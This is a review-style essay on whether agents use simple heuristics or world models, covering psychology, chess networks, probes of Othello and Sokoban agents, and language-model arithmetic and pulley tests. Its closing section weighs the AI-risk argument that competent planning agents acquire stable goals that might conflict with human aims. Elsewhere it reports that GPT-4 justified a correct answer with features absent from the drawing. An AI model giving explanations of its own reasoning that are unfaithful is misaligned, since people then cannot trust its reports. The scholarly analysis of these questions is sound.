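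Neither literature tests whether simple heuristics suffice for agents with many goals and little experience. In the recovery experiment, the models recovered from agents that had learned from only 500 steps had an average error of about 0.16, and those agents planned with estimates that were just as rough. The experiment included no simpler agent for comparison, while the contests between heuristics and regression used one question per data set. Simple assumptions might well beat bad estimates here too. For example, an agent could assume that any action it has rarely tried works half the time. If its choices followed that assumption across many goals, the observer's procedure would recover a probability of one half for each of those actions, and the heuristic would appear as part of the agent's world model.

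## Where a good heuristic comes from

Someone who knew nothing about the ramp would have had no reason to set the delivery robot's threshold at 40 successes instead of 10. Every heuristic relies on an assumption about its environment in this way. Suppose a person always guesses that the city with a football team is the larger one. If teams usually play in larger cities, this might be right 88% of the time. If the pattern were reversed, it would be right 12% of the time, so averaged over the two worlds the rule does no better than a coin toss.

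One response to less-is-more effects is that a simple agent only seems to manage without knowledge, because evolution, a designer or a training process already used that knowledge to choose its heuristic. Something did have to select the heuristic over its rivals. Take-the-best can look up nine cues in 362,880 orders, and each cue can count for or against an option, so there are about 186 million versions of the heuristic. Specifying one takes about 27 bits. Tallying ignores the order, so it needs only nine bits, one for the direction of each cue.

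The earlier process need not have had a world model. Natural selection only requires that animals with worse rules leave fewer descendants. *Two types of ecological rationality* (Dekker and Remic, 2018) quotes the economist Vernon Smith, who traces ecological rationality to both biological and cultural evolution. Both processes can eliminate rules that fail in an environment without representing that environment.

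Counting how often each rule succeeds is a slow way to tell similarly accurate rules apart. Someone would have to make about 1,900 decisions with each method to detect, with reasonable confidence, a difference as small as take-the-best's three-point lead over regression. A species or a profession can accumulate that much experience, but a newcomer to a city can't.

People can also learn a useful structure without feedback, as Hertwig and colleagues discuss. In experiments that Christina Leuker and colleagues published in 2018, some participants saw gambles in which large prizes were unlikely, and others saw gambles in which they were likely. When the experimenters later hid the probabilities, participants often inferred them from the size of the prize, using the relationship they had seen. They had learned a regularity of the environment, which is much less than a transition function.

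In other cases, a full model did come first. Lichtenberg and Şimşek's Tetris learners trained in a perfect simulator before playing by a simple rule. Whether a heuristic relies on an earlier model therefore depends on how it was developed.

### Choosing among heuristics

Someone who knows several heuristics also has to guess which one will work best. Todd and Gigerenzer (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Situations*, explain behaviour by the tools that people select from their adaptive toolbox in a particular kind of environment, but this doesn't explain how people make the selection. A person could compare the advantages and disadvantages of every strategy, but this would usually take longer than using the most accurate one. The comparison is also a strategy, which the person would have to choose somehow. *The importance of learning when making inferences* (2008) points out that this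 could lead to an infinite regress.

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, avoid the regress by replacing deliberation with reinforcement. SSL stands for strategy selection learning. Each strategy $i$ has an expectancy $q_i$, a running measure of how well it has paid, and a person uses it with probability

$$p_i=\frac{q_i}{\sum_j q_j}.$$

Each payoff raises the expectancy of the strategy that earned it. Suppose take-the-best and a rule that weighs every cue both start at 10, and a correct answer earns one point. After 20 uses of each, take-the-best has been right 18 times and the weighing rule 12 times. Their expectancies are now 28 and 22, so the person uses take-the-best 56% of the time. The preference grows slowly, and old successes still count after the environment changes.

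Experiments show this gradual adjustment. Rieskamp and Otto had people choose repeatedly between investments. Participants learned to rely on a single attribute when it determined the better investment, and to combine several when no single one did. *The importance of learning when making inferences* applies the theory to an experiment in which people paid for information. The participants did not foresee which strategy would succeed, and their behaviour at the end of the experiment resulted from learning.

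SSL learns which strategy works best on average, which is a drawback if problems differ. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn to predict each strategy's accuracy and running time from visible features of the problem. They then choose the strategy $s$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{reward from using } s\bigr]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{time that } s \text{ takes}\bigr],$$

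where $\gamma$ is the cost of a unit of time. For example, let a correct answer be worth 1 and each second cost 0.01. A one-cue rule takes 2 seconds and weighing all the cues takes 12.

| Type of problem | One-cue rule: accuracy | One-cue rule: net value | Weighing all cues: accuracy | Weighing all cues: net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues mostly agree | 95% | 0.93 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Cues conflict | 70% | 0.68 | 85% | 0.73 |

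If both types are equally common, the one-cue rule has the higher average value, 0.805 against 0.785. A person who learned only these averages would settle on that rule, but someone who noticed whether the cues conflict could switch between the strategies and average 0.83.

Lieder and Griffiths found that, with little practice, people learn to choose the sorting method that suits each list. Theories based on averages can't explain this. But in *When to use which heuristic*, they concluded that strategy selection learning (SSL) does explain how people adapt when all the problems are of one type.

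Neither chooser needs a transition function. SSL stores one number per strategy. Lieder and Griffiths's chooser uses a predictive model, but that model predicts how well and how fast a strategy will work, not what will happen in the environment. They mention a looser view in which each strategy corresponds to a model of the environment, so even SSL selects among models.

The chooser and its heuristics together make up one policy, so the recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to them as a whole. An observer might therefore recover a transition function from that policy even if no single heuristic contained one.

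### What the user has to know

Suppose two managers have the same sales records, and both treat customers as lost after nine months without a purchase. Buying habits have just changed in one manager's city, so the rule no longer works there, but neither manager knows this. A theory of rationality is externalist if whether a person is rational can depend on facts they have no access to. On a simple externalist view, the manager whose rule still works is rational and the other is not, although neither could tell whose rule still works.

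Reliabilism judges a belief by whether a reliable process produced it. In *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, Dusi proposes measuring that reliability relative to the environment in which a person reasons. Thorstad (2026), in *Ecological rationality without externalism*, observes that most theories of ecological rationality have been externalist. He develops a non-externalist alternative that still ties rationality to the environment, and applies it to people in poverty traps, where poverty itself makes it harder to escape. Such an account can treat the two managers alike.

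Externalists and their opponents disagree about how much the user of a heuristic must know, but neither side requires a world model. For an externalist, it can be enough that the rule fits the environment, even if the user has no idea why it works. If externalism is false, the user plausibly needs some accessible reason to expect the rule to work, which a record of past success could provide.

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) also addresses the regress, by separating the rationality of an action from the rationality of the deliberation that produced it. On this view, a person can act rationally without first settling how to decide how to decide.

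### Planning compiled into a policy

Chess is the clearest case of a heuristic learned from earlier computation with a model. A conventional chess program uses an exact model of the game to search through possible continuations before each move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to play without that search. The training positions came from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a conventional program that does search, spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take about 24 years to compute one at a time. A network with 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, learned to predict these estimates. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

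The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. It solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data, so it had not simply memorised positions. It was still much weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. In a tournament among programs, Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2711 and the network 2299, which implies the network would score about 9% against it.

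The network also needed some help from search in overwhelmingly won positions, where it rated many moves as near-certain wins and could switch between plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check those moves and pick one.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer network that outperforms that one. It has 191 million parameters and was trained on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. The network learned to predict how often the engine's search had tried each move. When it chose moves from a single calculation, it rated 2374, compared with 2299 for the older network on the same scale, and used about a fiftieth of the computation. When it instead evaluated the position after each legal move, it rated 2466.

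A network trained to imitate a search reaches different positions when it plays without one, so imitation is not quite the right training. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, therefore had Monroe's network play against itself without search and learn from the outcomes. Their highest-rated version gained only about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. Longer sequences remain a weakness, as the original network solved 99.9% of problems with a forced checkmate in one move but 58% of those that took five. Miłosz and colleagues reject the label "grandmaster" for such networks, whose ratings come from fast online games and contests between programs.

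A compiled skill can be narrow. A copy of the network trained only on puzzles had higher puzzle accuracy than the original (96.8%, up from 93.9%), but its playing strength was 258 points lower. A compiled skill can also depend on the environment staying the same. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), a network trained on Stockfish's judgements still found legal moves in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, but it played worse than programs that search, which can apply the same rules of movement from any starting position.

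These networks show that a policy can replace much of a planner's work during play. They are poor evidence that simple rules suffice, since each has hundreds of millions of parameters, or close to it, and learned from a planner. The next section covers whether they also look ahead internally.

### Whether the model or the policy is simpler

Compiling a plan into a policy can also be hopeless, even when the model is tiny. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct an environment whose state is a number $s$ between 0 and 1. There are two actions:

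$$\text{action 0: } s' = 2s \bmod 1, \qquad \text{action 1: } s' = 2s + 2^{-H} \bmod 1.$$

"Mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part, and $H$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step where $s$ is at least one half, and loses a small amount of reward each time it takes action 1.

The best policy is easiest to see in binary. Doubling $s$ moves each digit one place to the left, and $s$ is at least one half exactly when its first digit is 1. The digits therefore list the future rewards in order. Let $H$ be 4 and $s$ be 0.10110. Action 0 turns this into 0.0110. Action 1 adds one sixteenth, which gives 0.0111, and the new final 1 will earn a reward four steps from now. With a discount factor of 0.75 per step, that reward is worth 0.32 now. The fee is 0.21, so action 1 is better. If the fifth digit of $s$ had already been 1,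 action 0 would have been better.

So the best action depends only on digit $H+1$. As $s$ increases from 0 to 1, this digit keeps switching between 0 and 1, and the best action switches with it.

| $H$ | Straight pieces needed to draw the model, per action | Intervals in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | At most 3 | 32 |
| 10 | At most 3 | 2,048 |
| 20 | At most 3 | 2,097,152 |

Dong and colleagues prove that even a policy that earns 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with $H$. A network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide to represent it. A planner avoids this because each extra step of lookahead with the model doubles the number of pieces its policy can have.

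However, the policy's complexity depends on what the learner can express. "Look at digit $H+1$" is a short instruction for a program that receives the digits of $s$, and is hard only for a shallow network that receives $s$ as a single number. Dong and colleagues also found complex value functions in some randomly generated environments, so the effect isn't confined to their construction.

Dong and colleagues note that part of the state may be arbitrarily hard to model but have no effect on reward. For example, a delivery robot might pass a television on its route. Predicting the next picture would take an enormous model, but the robot's best policy is to ignore the screen.

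The difficulty of learning can differ as sharply as size. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) studies environments made of many features, each of which depends on only a few others. Suppose there are ten features with four possible values each, and each feature's next value depends on one current feature. For each action at each time step, the model needs $10\times 4^2 = 160$ probabilities. If each feature could depend on all ten, the model would need $10\times 4^{11}$, or about 42 million.

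For one family of such environments, Sun and colleagues prove that the number of trials a model-based learner needs grows only polynomially with the length of the task, while any learner in a broad model-free class needs exponentially many. Similarly, a person opening a lock with 20 switches needs about 20 tests if they can see what each switch does to its own bolt, but may need a million if they learn only whether the door opened.

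The proof gives the model-based learner a set of candidate models that includes the true one, a stronger assumption than it makes for the model-free learner. It also defines model-free learners as having access to the state only through the scores that candidate policies or value functions assign to it, so a richer set of candidates can reveal the state and remove the gap. Sun and colleagues cite results showing that the two kinds of learner need almost the same number of trials in environments small enough for the learner to list every state. Neither kind therefore needs fewer trials in general, even for a single goal.

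### Small data sets after pretraining

Simple rules do well on small samples partly because the models they are compared with are trained from scratch. In *Nature* in January 2025, Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues described TabPFN, a network trained beforehand on other problems. They generated about 130 million artificial tables from randomly drawn causal relationships and trained the network to predict hidden entries from the visible ones. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of the other rows, without further training. Its predictions approximate those of a Bayesian whose prior is the collection of artificial tables.

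On data sets with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN was more accurate than the strongest existing methods. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of other methods tuned for four hours. With half of the training rows, it did about as well as the best single method did with all of them. Its successor, TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, handles up to 50,000 rows. Its developers reported that it beat the default version of XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on every small or medium-sized classification data set they tried. They can also convert it into a compact set of decision trees that keeps most of its accuracy and runs much faster, which is another case of a simple predictor derived from a larger one.

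These tests weaken the argument from scarce data, but they did not include take-the-best or tallying, so they don't show that pretraining would overturn the 1999 results.

Pretraining can teach a learner how far to move from equal weights towards the estimated ones, which the learner in the earlier two-cue example had no way to know. If the squared difference between the true weights and equal ones averages 1 across many similar tasks, the fraction used in that example gives the lowest average error.

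The learned prior still assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones. On a task where the true weights differ from equality by 3, the same fraction gives an error of 5.92 after one observation, compared with 4.00 for the raw estimates.

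## What trained networks have been found to contain

A chess network that plays without search may still look ahead internally, and researchers cannot tell whether it does from its moves alone. They can look for the answer in its activations, the numbers it computes while choosing a move. Unlike with a brain, they can record and change every one of them.

### Reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict some feature of the world from a network's activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a network has two activations, 3 and −1, and the probe's weights for "this square is occupied" are 2 and 1. The score is $2\times 3 + 1\times(-1) = 5$, and a positive score means "occupied".

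If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations carry information about the square, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers *intervene* on the activations. Subtracting the probe's weights twice changes the activations to −1 and −3 and the score to −5, so the probe now outputs "empty". The researchers then run the rest of the network and check whether its output changes as it should for an empty square. They can also switch off part of a network, by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and see which abilities get worse.

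### A board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games. The network received each move as an arbitrary symbol and was never given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second network, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

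The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the share of squares each probe got wrong in the network layer where it did best.

| Type of probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Even in an untrained network, a probe gets about three quarters of the squares right, because some information about the moves passes straight through. The evidence for a learned representation of the board is the drop in the probe's error rate, from 25.4% in the untrained network to 1.7% in the trained one.

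To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position. There would have been 2.68 if the change had not affected the predictions. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because no sequence of moves in the training data leads to such a board.

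They concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong feature. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white, and linear probes can read this accurately. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers tested for a different feature from the one the network uses.

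The finding holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples. The models had learned very similar features.

All this is evidence for a state-tracking model. The activations represent the current board, but the network has no goal and does not compare possible moves by their results.

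### Two sets of rules in one network

Language models learn from text that many different processes produced. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) studied a small version of this by training single networks on two games at once. One variant of Othello flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line, so the same list of moves can leave different boards under the two sets of rules. The list doesn't identify the game until it includes a move that is legal in only one of them.

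The network used largely the same board representation for both games, and a probe trained on one game could steer predictions in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. The representations differed mainly for the squares where the two sets of rules often disagree. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the rules to a small group of components in the middle layers. In undecided games, 48% of the probability that the network assigned to moves legal in only one game went to moves legal in standard Othello. By steering those components, the researchers could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

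Another variant removes trapped discs from the board and allows many more moves. Of 20 million random training games under these rules, only about 19 would still fit the standard rules as well after ten moves. On games that fit both, probes read the standard board with 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. So the network kept track of a second board when its training often required one, but mostly dropped it when training almost never did, as one would expect from Nayebi's remark about untested distinctions.

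In a third variant, the rules stayed the same but the researchers scrambled the names of the squares. The network's representations of the two games looked unrelated, but a single rotation lined them up almost exactly. Varied training therefore seems to lead a network to learn shared structure rather than separate lists of answers. However, these were small networks trained on equal mixtures of two games, while a large language model learns from far more processes in very unequal amounts.

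### Plans inside a model-free agent

Unlike an Othello predictor, an agent that plays Sokoban takes actions of its own. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small maze. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there and may make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned Sokoban from 250 million steps of model-free training. Its designers gave it no world model, but they did give it a memory laid out like the maze, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. The agent updated this memory three times before every move.

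The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the network's activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". These probes were far more accurate than similar ones given only the maze. Their predictions usually formed connected routes that led the boxes to their targets.

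The routes grew gradually, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples the agent began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the routes came to match its later behaviour more closely. The agent began to solve extra puzzles with this thinking time at about the point in training when its plans became readable.

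Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They built mazes with a short and a long solution, and altered the activations so that the probes read "never" along the short one and a first step along the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the maze the long way. As a control, they altered the activations in random directions by a similar amount.

| Intervention | Layer | Success with probe's directions | Success with random directions |
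|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long way | 1 | 95% | 34% |
| | 2 | 90% | 30% |
| | 3 | 99% | 28% |
| Make it push a box the long way | 1 | 56% | 32% |
| | 2 | 73% | 31% |
| | 3 | 81% | 4% |

Random changes redirected the walking agent surprisingly often, so the first three rows are weaker evidence than they look. The result for boxes in the third layer is hard to explain unless the agent's choices depend on the plan.

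This comes close to a consulted model, but the probes recover only what the agent is going to do, whereas a transition function would cover every action it might take. The evidence that the agent rejects bad plans also consists of examples, with no count of how often it does so. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them, whether or not a separate part of it does the predicting. There is good evidence that this agent plans under that definition.

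The agent's grid-shaped memory suits Sokoban unusually well, and the game gives agents a particularly strong reason to look ahead because short-sighted moves can have permanent consequences. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more conventional design and in a similar agent that played a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

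In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activations with 92% accuracy, and interventions showed that the network's choice depended on such future moves. A network can therefore look ahead to some extent within a single calculation, without an external search.

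### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how language models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without written working. They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different arithmetic prompt and measured how far the answer shifted. The components they identified this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Within these components, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in a layer, were enough to produce the right answers.

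No single neuron performs the subtraction. Most respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range slightly more likely. As a simplified example of how such rules can combine, suppose one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers ending in 8, and a third for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two overlap on 158, 168 and 178, and all three overlap only on 158.

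Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fitted it fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, while accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still got many of the affected sums right because other rules also supported the correct answer. On average, more rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

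Each of these neurons is a heuristic in the psychological sense, but the whole system is far from frugal. It combines thousands of small votes for every answer, so it is closer to a weighted version of tallying than to take-the-best. The result doesn't bear directly on any of the three senses of "world model", since arithmetic involves no environment. It does show that a network can be highly accurate without the compact procedure an observer would expect.

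The researchers devised the patterns themselves and required only a 60% overlap to count a neuron as matching one. They point out that Llama 3 represents every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it cannot easily work digit by digit. A model that represents digits separately might use a different method.

In 2024 another group, including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, found many separate heuristics in the Othello network too. Nikankin and colleagues note that heuristics are enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, so finding them does not show that the network is brittle. The heuristics are also compatible with a board state that probes can read from the activations, although people have sometimes cited them as evidence against a world model. Some narrow rules could work out who owns each disc, and others could use that information to find legal moves. The study of heuristics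 concerns how the network calculates what the probes find represented in its activations.

### Good orbits and bad physics

Brittleness shows up when a network has to do something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, called an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. The probe briefly trains the network on a small new task whose answers depend only on the state of the world, then checks how the network generalises to cases it hasn't seen. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not examine activations.

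Their best-known example is a network that learned from the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted the next position with an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet had not moved. The researchers then retrained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

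where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and $r$ is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different law to them in each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five laws did not include distance at all. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

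One objection is that predicting orbits well doesn't require all of Newton's law. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to accelerate, so a light planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass. A network could therefore predict orbits almost perfectly without any information about the planet's mass, even though the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly met this objection. In the force test, they gave the network two true values from each solar system, after which only the distance still varied within a system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formulas were still nonsense. Learning to predict orbits evidently did not prepare these networks to learn Newton's law from a modest amount of data, but their activations might still have contained the distances and speeds in a form that the retraining did not use.

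The researchers also applied the test to Othello, using networks whose first choice was legal more than 99% of the time. They invented 100 tasks, each of which assigned a random yes or no to every board, and gave the network 100 examples of each task. Let $m(x)$ be the network's answer for a game $x$ after this training. The test measures two probabilities for pairs of games $x$ and $x'$:

$$P\bigl(m(x)=m(x') \mid \text{same board}\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad P\bigl(m(x)\neq m(x') \mid \text{different boards}\bigr).$$

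A network that generalises from the board should score well on both measures, where 1 is perfect. A network of the same general type as the original Othello network scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning the game did not make the network rely more on the board, and it made the network worse at telling boards apart.

The network was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. In training, it had to predict only those moves, and it had the whole game so far as input for each prediction. Training therefore did little to make it distinguish such boards.

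The same study's second set of results is more favourable. The researchers trained both kinds of network on three sensible questions about the board and measured their accuracy.

| Question | No Othello training | Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

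Othello training helped with all three, so the network must have learned something reusable about the board. The scores on the random tasks also depended heavily on the amount of retraining. The trained network scored 0.86 and 0.36 with 10 examples per task, and 0.58 and 0.85 with 500. The test is good evidence that the network doesn't automatically use the board as the basis for every new task, but weak evidence that the network has no representation of the board. The earlier interventions are strong evidence that it does have one.

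### Counting pulleys

Language models show a similar mixture of sound and superficial judgements about machines. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on pulley systems described in a programming language for drawing diagrams. A system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. It depends on how the ropes run, and a pulley that only redirects a rope does not increase it.

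The models estimated mechanical advantages that ranged from 1 to 5. They were exactly right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five values. Their estimates rose with the true value, and they mostly ignored irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope and the height of the ceiling. The best predictor of an estimate was the number of pulleys. After the researchers controlled for that number and the other features of the drawing, a higher true mechanical advantage still predicted higher estimates only for GPT-4o. Counting pulleys is a reasonable heuristic because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage. The models also tended to ignore stray pulleys that the researchers had drawn as distractions.

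In a second experiment, the models compared a working system with a jumble of the same parts. They chose the working one 81% of the time. Both drawings had the same number of pulleys, so the models could not have done this by counting them. In a third experiment, the false system looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. The two models that the researchers could still test were right 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers swapped the left and right drawings, success on a pair in one arrangement did not predict success in the other.

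These models apparently represented enough of the layout to recognise disorder, but not enough to follow a rope from the hand to the weight. They had at most a coarse state-tracking model. Robertson and Wolff examined only the models' answers, so they could not tell whether the models contained a better representation but did not use it.

### Whether larger models rely less on simple rules

Most of these networks are small or old by current standards, so larger models might depend less on narrow rules. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters at more than 1,400 points in their training. Three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the probability a model gives to a word: how common the word is, how often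 it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to theirs. The predictions of larger models diverged further from those based on the shortest word sequences, so size does reduce dependence on the crudest rules.

A correlation of this kind is weak evidence of how a model reaches its predictions. A model could predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is" by counting word sequences or by using knowledge of geography. The two methods would give different predictions mainly on unusual sentences, which make up a small part of ordinary text and could easily fall within the remaining 2%.

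The arithmetic study compares models of different sizes more directly. Nikankin and colleagues found the same reliance on narrow rules in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which is almost nine times larger than the main model they studied.

Networks sometimes replace a collection of memorised answers with something more compact. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe "grokking", in which a network appears only to memorise its training examples for a long time and then suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time. This supports the idea that a compact simulator can replace a long list of memorised answers, although it doesn't show how often that happens in large models. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a change of method in the arithmetic of Pythia, a language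 model whose developers published many intermediate versions, and found none. The final rules built up gradually, and narrow rules accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models contain mechanisms that vary widely in sophistication. This fits the evidence better than a general claim that language models do or do not have world models. However, none of these studies of language models tested whether a model can predict the results of its own actions, as a transition function requires.

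### How the tests can mislead

A probe can find structure that the network did not create. Li and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on definitions that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear record of facts such as which city is the capital of which country. A probe that finds a map of the world inside a language model may therefore have found a map that was already in the text. This is why Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw maze and the original Othello study included an untrained network.

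Interventions have the opposite weakness, because a large enough change can produce behaviour that never occurs naturally. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can control the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at its usual strength. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their method, which changes all eight layers of the network at once.

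Overall accuracy may not reveal a mechanism that matters only in rare cases. When Chawla and colleagues disabled the components that switch between two sets of Othello rules, the network still placed 96.4% of its probability on legal moves, down from 99.9%. But the probability it gave to moves legal only under the wrong rules rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%.

Failure on a behavioural test is also ambiguous. Vafa and colleagues gave a version of their force problem to three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting a sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Yet all three models can state Newton's law when asked, so they failed to apply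 knowledge they had.

A correct answer can be just as misleading if one trusts the model's explanation of it. When the models in the pulley study picked the working system over the jumbled one, they tended to justify the choice with features that weren't in the drawings. In one case, GPT-4 chose correctly but explained that the working system had more pulleys, when both had three.

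## What can be predicted about the internals of AI agents

Researchers have explained only a few mechanisms inside large models, and they can't rely on the models' own explanations. Forecasts about the internals of AI agents therefore depend mostly on what the agents can do. Arguments about the risks of advanced AI often use this chain of inference:

- An agent that is competent at many long tasks must have a world model.
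- An agent with a world model will plan with it.
- An agent that plans will have stable goals, which it pursues from one situation to the next.

If those goals conflicted with what people want, the agent's competence would make it dangerous. The evidence gets weaker at each step.

### From competence to stable goals

The recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues supports inferring that a competent agent has a world model, provided that the agent is good at varied goals that take many steps, in an environment where it can always try again. An agent with narrower competence may need only a partial world model, or none.

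The theorem shows that a world model can be recovered from a capable agent, but planning requires the agent to consult that model. To conclude that it does, we need a further premise about training, such as that a network learns a compact simulator and a search procedure more easily than a long list of separate answers. This premise holds for some networks and fails for others. The Sokoban agent formed plans, but Llama 3 does arithmetic with thousands of narrow rules.

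The theorem does not support the inference that an agent that plans also has stable goals, because its agent receives each goal as an input. The delivery robot goes to the office on one instruction and to the depot on the next, and it must do both well to meet the theorem's conditions. A conventional chess program also plans before every move, but it has no goal that lasts beyond the game.

Watching the agent's behaviour doesn't easily fill this gap. Richens and colleagues point out that the environment, the goal and the policy are linked, so an observer who knows two of them can infer something about the third. Their own procedure recovers the environment from the policy and the goals. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers the goal from the policy and a model of the environment, but usually needs to see the best policy in several environments to recover the goal fully. An observer who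 knows only the policy can explain it in several ways. For example, a robot that takes the ramp may want to reach the office and believe the ramp usually works, or want to stay at the depot and believe the ramp usually fails.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explicitly assume that an agent that searches for good plans will have coherent objectives. They consider this reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives. An agent could plan every email carefully and still pursue a different aim in each, depending on its instructions.

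### When training favours a planner

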